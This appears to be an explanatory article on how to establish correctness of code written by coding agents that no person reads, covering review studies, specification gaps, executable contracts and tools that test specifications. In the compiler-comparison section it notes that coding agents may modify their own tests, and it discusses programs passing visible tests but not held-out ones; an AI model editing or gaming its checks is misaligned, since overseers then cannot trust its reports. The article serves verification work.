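# Verifying software that no person has read: how to state and check correctness when machines write the code

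## What changes when nobody reads the code

Software verification means checking whether a program does what it should, and much of it has traditionally been done by reading code. A programmer writes source code, the text that is translated into a computer's instructions. Before the change enters the shared product, a colleague reads it, asks questions, and approves it or sends it back. Programmers call this code review, and they call the set of changes submitted for review a pull request.

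Coding agents now write code faster than people can read it, and some teams have stopped reading it, so they need another basis for trusting the software. A coding agent is a language model run in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a test, and a surrounding program called the harness carries it out and returns the result. The loop repeats until the model submits its work or something stops it. The builder of a program is the agent or system of agents that writes it, and the verifier is the agent, person or team that produces evidence about it.

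### What human review did

In 1976 Fagan set out a formal procedure in which a group inspected code line by line in long meetings. The meetings took too much time for most teams, and by the 2010s many had switched to using a software tool to comment informally on nearly every change. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird examined what this lighter form of review achieved at Microsoft. They watched and interviewed 17 employees, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by content.

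Finding defects was the top reason for reviewing code, ranked first by 44% of the programmers. Yet only 78 of the 570 review comments (14%) concerned defects. Of those, 65 dealt with logical slips, such as a wrong condition in an if clause, and five with security. Comments on readability, coding practice and unused code made up 29% of the total. The 14% does not measure what share of the defects reviewers caught, because nobody counted the defects in the changes.

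A more recent figure has a similar limit. Osmani, who helps build a coding tool, cites in *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026) a retrospective analysis by the AI company Anthropic. It found that an automated reviewer would have stopped about one in three of the bugs that later caused incidents on the company's claude.ai service, had it examined each change. All those bugs had passed whatever checks the changes did receive, so the sample contains only failures and can't show how often human reviewers catch bugs. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) cites the handbook *Code Complete* for the textbook position that review is among the more effective ways of catching bugs but still misses some.

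The Microsoft interviews suggest why reviewers so seldom found deep problems. Respondents said that finding defects required more understanding of a change than any other purpose of review. Nine in ten needed longer to review files they did not know, and 82% thought that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, mostly deeper. To understand a change, a reviewer had to learn why it was made, which one tester called the biggest information need in review. So reviewers were also comparing the code with what somebody intended, and they did this without having written the code or sharing all of the author's assumptions.

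Code review had social uses too. It taught newcomers the system and prepared "backup developers" for parts that only one or two experts knew. Managers valued it because it kept anyone from changing the product in secret. It also recorded who wrote and who approved each change, which mattered when something broke.

### How teams came to stop

The most obvious reason code goes unread is its volume. Agents started more than 40% of all pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). That figure doesn't measure how many of the changes anyone read. Osmani reports that the typical Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and he doubts that anyone reads eight times as much with care. *A Case Study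 in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites a study in which one practitioner saw a week's changes grow from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' patches with the reference solutions in a standard benchmark and found that the agents' patches were consistently longer, which makes each one harder to check.

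In January 2026 the entrepreneur Dan Shapiro gave the trend a scale. *The Five Levels* borrows from the levels of driving automation that the US road safety agency set out in 2013. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *The Five Levels*, lists them, counting from zero:

| Level | Shapiro's name | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spicy autocomplete | Writes the code, accepting or pasting in suggestions |
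| 1 | Coding intern | Hands over unimportant snippets and reviews them in full |
| 2 | Junior developer | Works in a pair with the model and reviews every line |
| 3 | Developer | Reviews code full time while the model writes most of it |
| 4 | Engineering team | Works on specifications and plans while agents do the rest |
| 5 | Dark software factory | Designs the system that turns specifications into software |

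Reading code is the whole job at level 3 and no longer part of it at level 4. When Shapiro published the scale, he knew only a handful of people at level 5, all in teams of fewer than five. Willison had talked to one team that worked in much this way, the AI team at the security company StrongDM, where nobody reviews the code its agents write.

Robert C. Martin, whose book *Clean Code* taught many programmers to write for human readers, announced on 23 July 2026 that his strategy was "to not read any of the code written by my agents", since only then could he benefit from their speed. Instead, he checked their work with unit tests, acceptance tests, quality metrics, test coverage and mutation testing, which plants small faults in a program to see whether its tests detect them. He wrote that this gave him very high confidence. *No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief* (2026) describes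 the two camps that formed within days, one insisting that programmers read every line and the other calling reading code a bad habit.

Martin then gave up his elaborate checks, but he did not go back to reading the code. On 19 August he was still doing hard, focused work to control the agents, while saying "I barely look at the code" (quoted in Goldsmith, 2026, *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code*). By mid-September he had concluded that the agents had improved so much that "the need for my harness was obviated" (quoted in Fowler, 2026, *Fragments*). His confidence, which had rested on the checks in July, now rested largely on the agents. Outsiders can hardly judge whether that was justified because, as Fowler complains, Martin's posts contain very little detail.

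Less famous programmers have described the same change in more detail. McCreary (2026) writes in *I don't write code anymore* that he reviewed every generated line in late 2025. Early in 2026 he wrote the tests himself and told the model to make them pass. By spring the model was writing the tests and he was reviewing them, and in October he reported that AI wrote the code and the tests and reviewed the changes too. Each step removed some of the evidence that had come from a person. Bouchery (2026), in *I No Longer Read My Agents' Code*, also stopped reading the code but has very different grounds for trusting it. He relies on an up-to-date specification and on tests that the agent derives from it before writing any code.

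### Understanding, and whether reading supplied it

Opponents of leaving code unread argue mainly that people need to understand it, though they also worry about missed bugs. In *Coding is NOT solved*, Ewerlöf (2026) argues that nobody can be responsible for what they do not understand, and that people will need that understanding to repair the system when the AI fails. He exempts personal tools, prototypes, throwaway automation whose results are easy to inspect, and software built to do harm. For other software, the effort spent on understanding should increase with the risk, which depends on the industry, how many people a failure would affect, and how well the system can contain and reveal the failure.

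In *Why write code in 2026*, Turnbull (2026) doubts that reading code is enough. Most of his code is AI-generated, but he still writes some by hand because when he only reads and approves code, he feels less ownership of it and lets poor work through. A 2026 study by Balepur and colleagues, cited by Ferris and Bonilla, gives this worry some experimental support. Coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them understanding the code less well, and most of the early advantage vanished when they had to extend the program without the agent.

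Seemann first asks, as objectors do, how anyone could know that unread code is correct. He answers that looking at code "was never foolproof". Programmers misread their own work, reviewers overlook errors, and people who write tests forget cases. A process in which nobody reads the code needs only to do better than human teams, which were never perfect either. Seemann sees no inherent barrier to this, though he does not claim that it has happened yet.

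The Microsoft data support him on defects, but reading code did more than catch bugs. A process could let fewer bugs through than human review and still leave nobody able to explain the system. Majors (2026), in *AI demands more engineering discipline*, reports a view common among good engineers, that a team's real product is its shared understanding of its software. She adds that people store this understanding badly, because they forget, grow used to repetition and miss small details, and their picture of the system drifts away from what users experience. If she is right, the understanding lost when people stop reading code was valuable but less reliable than defenders of reading remember. Bouchery's answer is to move the understanding into the specification and keep the code readable for when somebody needs it. Another answer is to hold agents to a speed that people can govern. Fowler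 sees a case for this in the November 2026 instalment of *Fragments*, after the programmer Steve Yegge found that an unpaced software factory disrupted even a small online game with about a dozen people working on it.

### What "correct" means, and four ways to miss it

Anyone who gives up reading needs an exact account of what the reading was supposed to establish. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, take one from the requirements researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. It has four parts. The requirement R is what the people who want the software need to be true in the world. The specification S is a statement of what the program must do, in words or in a form that a machine can check. W stands for the assumptions about the environment in which the program will run. P is the program. Development has succeeded when two statements hold:

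S ∧ W ⊨ R  (S and W together imply R)

P ⊨ S  (P satisfies S)

In an online shop, the requirement R is that each customer pays exactly once for each order. The assumption W is that every order has its own number, and that a phone that loses its connection and tries again sends the same number. The specification S is that the program makes exactly one charge for each order number it receives. Together, S and W imply R, because one charge per number and one number per order give one charge per order. The remaining task is to check whether the program P satisfies S.

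A test is an input, or a sequence of inputs, plus an oracle, which determines whether the output is right. Here a test might send order 17 twice, with an oracle that checks for a single charge. A property is a rule that must hold across many machine-generated inputs. For example, the number of charges must equal the number of distinct order numbers, whatever mix of orders and retries arrives. A proof is a chain of reasoning showing that the rule holds for every possible sequence, and a program called a proof checker can verify it. All three are executable checks, statements of correctness that a machine can evaluate without human judgment at that moment.

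If both statements hold, and W is true where the program runs, the customer pays once. If the customer pays twice or never, then S and W did not suffice for R, P did not satisfy S, or W was false. Sion and April call these failures the requirement, conformance and model gaps. Their fourth gap, the evaluation gap, concerns the evidence. It occurs when a program passes the available tests but does not satisfy the specification those tests stand for.

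| Gap | Where it lies | In the shop | What can close or narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Between R and S | S forbids a second charge but never demands a first, so a program that charges nobody satisfies it | A person who approves S, helped by tools that find ambiguities and contradictions |
| Conformance | Between S and P | P records the order number only after the bank replies, so a quick retry causes a second charge | Tests, properties and proofs |
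| Evaluation | Between the visible tests and S | The visible test retries only after the first charge is complete, and passes | Tests that the builder cannot see |
| Model | Between W and the real environment | A new version of the phone app gives every retry a fresh number | Observation of the running system |

The evaluation gap can be measured as the probability that a program passes the visible tests minus the probability that it passes the held-out tests. Both sets of tests come from the same specification, but the builder can see and run only the visible ones. If 95 of 100 programs pass the visible tests and 70 pass the held-out tests, the gap is 25 percentage points.

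Checking against a specification can close only the conformance gap, as Sion and April point out, and tests close it only for the inputs they try. The evaluation gap depends on who may see which tests, so closing it takes an agreement between builder and verifier as well as more checking. No check against S can close the other two gaps. R depends on what people need and W on the state of the world, so a program can satisfy S perfectly while either is wrong. A person reading the code had some chance of noticing, for instance by asking why the shop assumed that retries keep their number. When nobody reads the code, someone has to look for such assumptions in the specification and question them.

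### The compiler precedent

Programmers have stopped reading code once before. Almost nobody reads the machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code. Martin defends his practice with this comparison. According to Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026), he has learned, within limits, to trust "a properly constrained AI" as he trusts a compiler.

Ferris and Bonilla trace how people came to trust compilers. FORTRAN, in 1957, replaced large amounts of hand-written machine code with automatic translation. As inspecting each instruction became less practical, other forms of assurance replaced it. McCarthy and Painter proved a small compiler for arithmetic expressions correct in 1967. By 1973 the US National Bureau of Standards had conformance suites, which are collections of test programs that a FORTRAN compiler should handle correctly. Translation validation, from 1998, checks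 each translation separately, so nobody has to trust the compiler in general. In 2009 Leroy described a realistic compiler with a formal proof of correctness. In 2011 Yang and colleagues reported on randomised differential testing, which feeds the same random programs to several compilers and compares the results. If the results differ, at least one compiler is wrong.

Leroy's compiler came more than half a century after FORTRAN, and by 2009 hardly any programmer was still reading machine code. People relied on compilers well before the strongest evidence arrived, helped by long use and by errors that came to light and got fixed. The precedent shows that trust can move from reading to other evidence, but not that people wait for that evidence before they stop reading.

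Coding agents also differ from compilers in ways that matter for the checks. A compiler receives its S in a language with defined rules, so there is a definite answer to whether its output is faithful. A coding agent starts from a request that may be vague, so it has to invent part of S. In the October 2026 *Fragments*, Fowler reports that David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Rails, expects agents to write in ever lower-level languages until they reach the processor's own microcode. The programmer Sam Ruby asks in reply what people will then "keep, edit and trust as the source of truth".

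A second difference is repeatability. As Osmani notes, an agent does not reliably give the same answer twice, so engineers cannot certify it once, as they did older code generators, and then trust all its output. Each program it writes needs its own evidence, which makes translation validation a closer model than the verified compiler. Ferris and Bonilla add that agents act in environments that change as they work, that many are proprietary and hard to inspect, and that they may modify their own tests. Unlike a compiler, which cannot edit its conformance suite, a coding agent often has write access to the tests used to decide whether its work is finished.

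## Turning what is wanted into checks a machine can run

*The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) points out that once a coding agent has filled in the vague parts of a request, it is hard to tell from the finished code which assumptions came from the developer and which from the agent. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the distance between what a user means and what the program does the intent gap, which includes both the requirement gap and the conformance gap. Someone has to turn the request into executable checks to narrow this gap, preferably before the agent builds on its guesses.

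### One sentence, two programs

Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of whole numbers. Given [1,2,3,2,4], a programmer could keep one copy of each number and return [1,2,3,4], or drop every number that occurs more than once and return [1,3,4]. Both results fit the request. A language model typically writes a one-line function that keeps one copy, and nothing in the function indicates that the request was ambiguous. The example comes from HumanEval, a standard set of small Python problems, by way of *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023), where the programmer wanted [1,3,4].

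A postcondition, which is a statement that must hold of a function's output for every valid input, can settle which reading is meant. For the second reading it takes two lines of Python, where `items` is the list that goes in and `out` is the list that comes out:

```
assert all(items.count(x) == 1 for x in out)
assert all(x in out for x in items if items.count(x) == 1)
```

The first line requires every number in the output to occur exactly once in the input. The list [1,2,3,4] fails it, because 2 occurs twice in the input. The second line requires every number that occurs once in the input to appear in the output, so a function cannot pass by returning an empty list. The list [1,3,4] satisfies both lines.

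The outputs [4,3,1] and [1,1,3,4] also satisfy the postcondition. It covers only what somebody thought to specify, which didn't include the order of the output or whether a number may repeat. The person who made the request probably had expectations about both.

In larger programs, gaps like these can keep the software from working at all. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. A coding agent received an incomplete request and could question a second model, which played the client and knew the full requirements. The agent then built the software without further help, and it passed a task only if the software passed every acceptance test. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of the tasks when it could not ask questions, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when given the full requirements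 from the start. The best of the nine models in the main comparison, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% after asking questions.

Most of GPT-5.6 Luna's failures when it asked no questions therefore came from missing information, not from an inability to program. But when Li and colleagues tested the agents' understanding, the agents still gave wrong answers on between 3% and 6% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully disclosed, depending on the model. Human clients may also be harder to question than the simulated one, which had every requirement in front of it.

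### Four forms of specification

Many teams now practise spec-driven development, in which someone writes a specification before the agent writes code. The specification is typically prose in a Markdown file, according to *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026). The file preserves intentions that would otherwise be lost when the chat session ends, but a machine cannot check a program against it without first interpreting the prose. Lahiri describes four forms of specification that a machine can check, from least to most complete.

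| Form | Example | What it covers | Main cost | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-output example | [1,2,3,2,4] must give [1,3,4] | One input | A moment of someone's attention | One case separates the likely readings |
| Contract checked at run time | The two assertions above | Every input that occurs while the program runs | Stating a general rule, and some running time | The rule is easy to state and an alarm during use still helps |
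| Logical contract | The same rule, stated for all lists in a language such as Dafny | Every valid input | A more exact statement and a proof | A failure on a rare input would be expensive |
| Domain-specific language | A description of a network message, from which a tool generates the code that reads it | Everything the language can express | Designing or learning the language, and a generator worth trusting | The same narrow kind of program is needed again and again |

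An example is easy to judge because a person doesn't have to think about the general case. But an incorrect function can satisfy it by accident, returning [1,3,4] for this list and the wrong result for every other list. Lahiri recommends using examples for the points where different models would be likely to write different programs.

Contracts state a rule instead, and models can draft them. Endres and colleagues had models write postconditions from the comments describing Java functions, then tried them on Defects4J, a collection of historical bugs in large projects. The postconditions caught 64 of the bugs. One was in a function that should reverse a line's direction but kept only about ten digits of precision. GPT-4, a 2023 model, wrote the obvious rule that the new direction must be the exact opposite of the old one, which the faulty function violated.

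A more complete postcondition is not always better. For a function that replaces spaces with underscores, and longer runs of spaces with a dash, GPT-4 wrote one assertion meant to cover the whole behaviour, but it was wrong and failed on correct output. A simpler assertion from GPT-4 required only that the output contain no spaces. It is too weak to catch most mistakes, but it never raises a false alarm. Teams can start with such rules and add others when they are sure of them.

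A run-time contract detects a violation only when it happens. In the online shop, an assertion that counts charges per order number may fail only after the customer has paid twice. A logical contract rules out the double charge before the program runs, provided somebody proves that the program satisfies it. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (Hickey, 2026) reports that asking an agent to specify and verify its own code multiplied the cost of five systems components in Rust by less than 2.9 in every case, and by less than 1.4 in three of them. These figures come from one model and three runs per condition, and they don't cover large systems. The extra cost would be easy to justify for code that moves money.

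A specification written in a domain-specific language is complete enough for a tool to generate the program from it. Lahiri describes 3DGen, in which agents translate the prose documents that define network protocols into a small formal language called 3D. A compiler then produces provably correct parsers, the programs that read incoming data. The system has done this for 20 standard formats. More ordinary examples have existed for years. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) mentions tools that generate web server skeletons from OpenAPI interface descriptions and certified embedded code from Simulink models. All of these domains are narrow and have a settled vocabulary, but most application software has no such language.

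### Asking only the questions that matter

Every request leaves far more open than a person has time to settle, and many of the open points make no difference to the result. TiCoder, a system that Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe and test, looks for the points that do make a difference. It has a model generate many candidate programs and many tests from the same request, and runs every test on every program. If *p* candidates pass a test and *f* fail it, the test's score is

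score = min(*p*, *f*) / max(*p*, *f*)

TiCoder shows the user the test with the highest score and asks whether it is right. Suppose five of eight candidate programs for the duplicates request keep one copy of each repeated number and three drop repeated numbers altogether. Three programs pass the test that [1,2,3,2,4] gives [1,3,4] and five fail it, so its score is 3/5. A test on [1,2,3] scores 0, because all eight programs give the same output and the user's answer would eliminate none of them. If the user accepts the first test, TiCoder discards the five programs that fail it. If the user rejects it, TiCoder discards the three that pass. The user can also answer that the function need not handle such an input, and TiCoder then keeps all eight. Accepted tests remain as executable checks for later versions.

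Fakhoury and colleagues tested this with 15 programmers on three short Python tasks. For each task, the participants had to find the correct program, if there was one, among five suggestions, four of which contained bugs. Without TiCoder, they judged correctly 40% of the time. When they first answered yes or no to two proposed tests, they judged correctly 84% of the time and reported much less mental effort. In a third version, where they had to supply the expected output themselves, they judged correctly 64% of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement over 40%.

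Results from the two versions differed clearly on one task, which asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the proposal that [1,2,4,6] gives 0 correctly accepted it. When participants had to fill in the answer themselves, half wrote 3. It seems easier to recognise a correct example than to produce one, but Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it.

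The experiment was small and favourable to the tool. Nine of the 15 participants came from academia, although Lahiri calls them professional developers. The requests were fixed, nobody could edit the code, and the researchers had selected tests that would expose one or two of the faulty suggestions. A wrong answer from a user also removes the correct program from the list. A larger trial used the reference solution to answer the questions, so no answers were wrong and the results are an upper limit on what real users could achieve. On one benchmark in that trial, GPT-4-32k's top program was correct for 67% of problems before any questions and 82% after a single yes-or-no question. Four more questions added only two points.

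TiCoder relies on disagreement among the candidate programs, which is an imperfect sign of ambiguity. If all eight programs keep one copy of each number, no test can separate them, and the user who wanted [1,3,4] is never asked. Programs can also disagree about a clear request because some of them contain bugs. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by starting from questions. It has a model list possible questions, drops those that the request already answers, and writes two plausible answers to each of the rest. It then generates three programs per answer and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. It keeps a question only if, on some input, at least two programs for one answer give the same output and at least two for the other answer agree on a different output. Requiring two matching programs per answer keeps a single buggy program from creating a false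 question.

On a benchmark that lists the questions an agent should ask, 45% of CONTRA's questions were on the list, and it asked 38% of the listed questions, averaged over four models. The figures for ClarifyGPT, an older method that, like TiCoder, looks for disagreement among programs, were 17% and 28%. Models left to decide for themselves whether to ask usually didn't, and GPT-5.5 asked only 15% of the listed questions. Even the best method, limited to five questions per task, missed most of what it should have asked. The tasks were short programming problems, and Lahiri notes that for anything large, generating enough candidate programs to compare becomes expensive.

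### The Verification Contract

Questions and examples settle individual points, but somebody still has to decide when there is enough evidence to accept the whole program. Sion and April propose a written Verification Contract that states what must be demonstrated before the program is accepted. For each requirement, the contract lists guarantees, the evidence each guarantee needs, and the questions the specification leaves open. A guarantee is a claim that a single counterexample can refute. An agent on the verifier's side may draft the contract, but a person approves it before any code exists, so the builder cannot adjust the claims to fit what it has built.

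One of their sample requirements is that retrying a payment never creates a second transaction. For the online shop, the contract might contain these entries:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Guarantee 1 | The first request with a new order number leads to exactly one charge |
| Guarantee 2 | Repeating the number after that charge is complete leads to no further charge |
| Guarantee 3 | Repeating the number while the charge is still in progress leads to no further charge |
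| Evidence | Property tests over random sequences of orders, lost connections and retries; tests that catch every mutant (a copy of the program with one small deliberate fault) of the code that recognises repeats |
| Open questions | Is an empty order number valid? Does a number belong to a customer or to one login session? May a customer try again under the same number after the bank declines the card? |

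Guarantee 1 rules out the program that satisfies the requirement by charging nobody. The guarantee still needs work, because a declined card leads to no charge at all (see the last open question). The person approving the contract has to answer that question or accept that the builder will answer it.

Suppose the agent delivers the faulty program that records an order number only after the bank replies. A property test sends order 17, drops the connection before the reply arrives, and sends order 17 again. The program charges twice, which breaks guarantee 3. In Sion and April's sample report, a counterexample of this kind blocks the release. Under the contract, the report also lists what nobody has verified, so the person deciding on the release can see it. In this case, nobody has verified retries that reach different copies of the service at the same moment, because the test environment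 contains only one copy.

Sion and April's experiment gave verifiers the specification directly, so it did not test the contract itself, and the samples are illustrations. It produced some evidence for working from the specification before seeing the code. Verifiers that did so raised at least one open question in 91% of runs. In one service, the researchers had deliberately left several points open, including whether an empty retry key was valid. Verifiers using the same model as the builder asked about the empty key in eight of ten runs when they started from the specification, and never when they had the code from the start. Code always does something with an empty key, so a verifier that has seen the code may no longer consider the question open. A verifier built on another company's model also started from the specification but never asked about the key, so starting there does not guarantee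 that such questions come up.

The main reason to expect people to keep up with the contract is that it grows with the number of requirements and risks, while the code can grow much faster. Whether they would read it carefully is unknown. TiCoder's results suggest including concrete sequences, such as the two requests for order 17, because people were better at judging proposed examples than at working out answers themselves.

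### Whether the specification replaces the code

If people approve specifications and agents write everything else, people may treat the specification as the real program. Some teams practise what *Spec-Driven Development* calls spec-as-source, in which people edit only the specification and a tool regenerates the code after every change. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) had a model write a 926-word specification of a coding agent. He gave the specification to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which produced a working program in a single Python file. He then gave that program the same specification, and it produced a second working agent. Monperrus concludes that the specification is what people should keep and review, because anyone can regenerate the implementation.

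He checked both programs by hand, and he leaves open whether the method extends to specifications of 10,000 words or more. StrongDM, the company whose AI team does not review its agents' code, has published at least one specification that long. It is called Attractor, runs to about 34,900 words, and was published without an implementation. The 926-word version is probably short partly because of its subject. A model that has learned what coding agents usually do can fill many gaps the way the author would have wanted, but it could not do the same for one company's refund policy.

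Hickey goes further and proposes that people review only formal specifications and treat code and proofs as disposable. He estimates that this would cut the material for review by more than 90%, but he has not yet measured the reduction.

Gabriella Gonzalez rejects the whole idea in Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), arguing that a document precise enough to produce a working program reliably has to turn into code or something very like it. Her example is Symphony, an OpenAI program that assigns a coding agent to every open task on a list. OpenAI publishes its specification and invites readers to have an agent build it in any language. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026), in *Open-source spec para sa Codex orchestration*, present Symphony as the work of a team that had decided to have no human-written code in its repository. Gonzalez found that the specification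 contained database fields, the exact formula for the delay between retries, and whole algorithms in pseudocode. It was a sixth as long as the accompanying implementation. When she asked Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell, the program had several bugs, and even after fixes it made no progress on a simple sample task.

On length, the duplicates example supports her. One line closes every gap that the earlier postcondition left open:

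```
assert out == [x for x in items if items.count(x) == 1]
```

Everything to the right of the equals signs is a complete program for the task. Sorting is the opposite case, because two conditions specify every sorting program, however long: the output must contain the same elements as the input, and no element may be greater than the next. A specification can be much shorter than the code when a few rules determine the behaviour, but not when the behaviour consists of many separate decisions. Symphony is mostly of the second kind, since no general principle determines how long to wait before a retry. Its specification is still a sixth of the length of the code, so there is much less to read, though the Haskell attempt suggests that it was not yet enough to build from.

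Her other argument is that precise specifications fail too. YAML, a widely used format for configuration files, has an extremely detailed specification and a conformance suite, yet she notes that most implementations do not follow it fully. Brooker (2025), in *On the success of 'natural language programming'*, accepts that prose is ambiguous. He points out that a common bug in implementations of Paxos, a method by which computers agree on a value, comes directly from the wording of a well-known description. But he does not think ambiguity makes prose unworkable, because customers have always described what they want in ordinary language and programmers have always filled the gaps with context and further conversation. He argues that the specification emerges from repeated rounds of building and correcting, and that people turn to formal notation where an exact answer matters. He admits that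 in those cases it may not be obvious that another round is needed.

*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a study in which an agent's specification went through 14 cycles of refinement against the code. Checking the new implementation took another 17 cycles, and the process removed 201 defects before a person ran the program. According to the technology site allthings.how, OpenAI's team had its agent Codex implement Symphony in five more languages to expose ambiguities in the specification. Monperrus recommends the same check, since a difference between two independent implementations points to something the specification leaves open. The check works like TiCoder on the scale of a whole system and has the same weakness, because implementations by one model may share a misreading.

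Tests can supply much of the precision that prose lacks. Breunig (2026), in *All You Need is Specs?*, describes whenwords, a library he released without code that turns times into phrases such as "five hours ago". Users receive a description and a set of tests, and their own agent writes the library in whatever language they need. Willison (2026), in *A Software Library with No Code*, was astonished at how far agents could get with good tests that are not tied to one programming language, though Breunig is more cautious about the idea. The library had 125 tests in January 2026, when Breunig wrote about it, and about 750 by the time of *the spec driven development triangle* (2026), two months later.

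Keeping such a library working is harder than releasing it. Any change to the description might break the version that some agent writes in some language, and bugs are hard to trace because users' copies fail in different ways. An ordinary codebase preserves every decision made in writing it, including those nobody thought to specify, but an agent regenerating the code can make those decisions differently each time. Anyone who wants to discard code and regenerate it must therefore first write tests for everything users rely on. That is manageable for a library that handles phrases about time, but the database SQLite has 51,445 tests, and Breunig says he would not build on a version of a database that existed only as a specification.

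## Testing the specification before trusting it

If the online shop's specification only forbids charging twice for the same order number, a program that never charges anyone satisfies it. The program passes every test derived from the specification, including the held-out tests, and a proof checker confirms that it satisfies the specification for every possible input. These checks can catch a bug in the code, but a fault in the specification carries over into all of them. If nobody reads the code either, the shop may not notice the problem until it finds that no payments have arrived.

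This has happened to carefully verified software. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Fonseca and colleagues of three formally verified distributed systems. One of them, IronFleet, handled each request exactly once, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the code that recognises repeated requests, and the program still passed verification. In the shop, code like this prevents the second charge. A later tool, IronSpec, found ten specification bugs in six verified systems, and each bug let an incorrect program pass.

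### Too weak and too strong

A function's specification usually has a precondition as well as a postcondition. The precondition states which inputs are valid. It is too weak if it accepts an invalid input and too strong if it rejects a valid one. A postcondition is too weak if it accepts a wrong output for some valid input and too strong if it rejects a correct one.

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, illustrate the four faults with binary search. The function receives a sorted list and a number *k*. It must return the leftmost position of *k*, counting from 0, or −1 if *k* is not in the list. Each of four faulty specifications gives the wrong verdict on one kind of test case:

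| Fault | What the specification says | Test case that exposes it | Effect on programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strong | Each number must be greater than the one before | Valid input: [10,20,20,20,30] | A proof says nothing about lists with repeated numbers |
| Precondition too weak | The list must have the stated length | Invalid input: [3,2,3], which is not sorted | A correct binary search fails, because it relies on the order |
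| Postcondition too strong | The output must be a position where *k* occurs | Right output: −1 for *k* = 24 in [10,20,20,20,30] | No program can satisfy it when *k* is missing |
| Postcondition too weak | *k* must occur at the position returned | Wrong output: 3 for *k* = 20 in the same list, where the leftmost 20 is at 1 | A program that finds any occurrence passes |

A stronger precondition makes a specification easier to satisfy, because the program may do anything with the inputs that the precondition excludes. Wrong programs can therefore pass verification when the precondition is too strong or the postcondition is too weak. *Path2Spec* (2026) similarly requires that an ideal specification neither narrow the inputs nor loosen the outputs compared with a correct reference. A precondition that is too weak or a postcondition that is too strong is more likely to be noticed, because it makes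 correct programs fail.

Many papers describe these faults with the words "sound" and "complete", but define them differently. Agarwal and colleagues call a specification sound if it accepts nothing wrong and complete if it accepts everything right. Lahiri uses the two words the other way round. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls a precondition that excludes valid inputs unsound, whereas Agarwal and colleagues call it incomplete. The terms "too weak" and "too strong" avoid this problem if the writer makes clear which part of the specification they describe.

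### Running a specification without a program

A specification written in logic cannot be run on a test case as a program can. Agarwal and colleagues work with Verus, a tool that checks programs in the language Rust against logical specifications. Their evaluator first uses Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts the case or that it rejects it. If neither proof succeeds, the evaluator translates the specification into ordinary Rust code, which returns true or false for the test case. In binary search, for example, the condition "*k* occurs at no position from 0 to *n* − 1" becomes a loop that checks each position.

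The translation works only if every "for all" covers a finite range, since a loop over all whole numbers would never end. This restriction seems to matter little for small problems. For at least 86% of the problems in the benchmark, some model wrote a specification that the evaluator could handle and that passed every test case.

Ordinary tests supply valid inputs and right outputs. Wrong outputs take more work to get, but a tool can make them by altering right ones. Lahiri describes scoring a specification by the fraction of altered outputs it rejects when each is paired with its original input.

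The two-line postcondition for the duplicates request rejects the altered outputs [], [1,3] and [1,2,3,4] but accepts [4,3,1] and [1,1,3,4], so it scores 3/5. Lahiri measures the fraction of altered outputs that a specification rejects, rather than requiring it to reject them all, because some may be acceptable to the user.

The method needs no program, so a team can use it before the agent starts building. In the shop example, sending order 17 twice should lead to one charge. If the team changes that result to zero charges, a specification that only forbids a second charge will still accept it, which shows that the specification is too weak.

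People miss such faults even when they are looking for them. Lahiri's example is a specification by GPT-4 for a function that returns the common elements of two lists, *a* and *b*. It says that no element may occur twice in the result, and that

x ∈ result ⇒ (x ∈ a and x ∈ b)

Expert reviewers had labelled this specification strong, but for the lists [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], it accepts the empty list as well as [2,3]. The empty list passes because it has no elements that could break either rule. Replacing ⇒ ("implies") with ⇔ ("if and only if") fixes this by requiring every common element to appear. Across the whole evaluation, automated tests found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones, all of which human labelling had missed.

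Altered outputs are most useful when they resemble actual program mistakes. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) got their altered outputs from faulty programs. For one of their two benchmarks, they ran 1,618 wrong solutions that people had submitted to programming contests and 969 programs that a model had given one bug each.

### Looking for a second program

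Once a program exists, a tool can look for a different program that the specification also allows. DafnyCert, by Silva and colleagues, makes small changes to a function that verifies in the language Dafny. It keeps the changed versions that still verify, and runs them and the original on up to 200 valid inputs. If any two of these programs give different outputs for the same input, the specification allows both outputs, and Silva and colleagues call such a specification weak. Anyone can confirm the result by verifying the two programs and running them on that input.

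One function in the collection calculates how many more rungs a ladder needs so that no step is too long. Its postcondition required only that the answer not be negative. DafnyCert replaced the function with one that always returns 0, and the replacement passed verification. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a longest allowed step of 1, the original returned 462.

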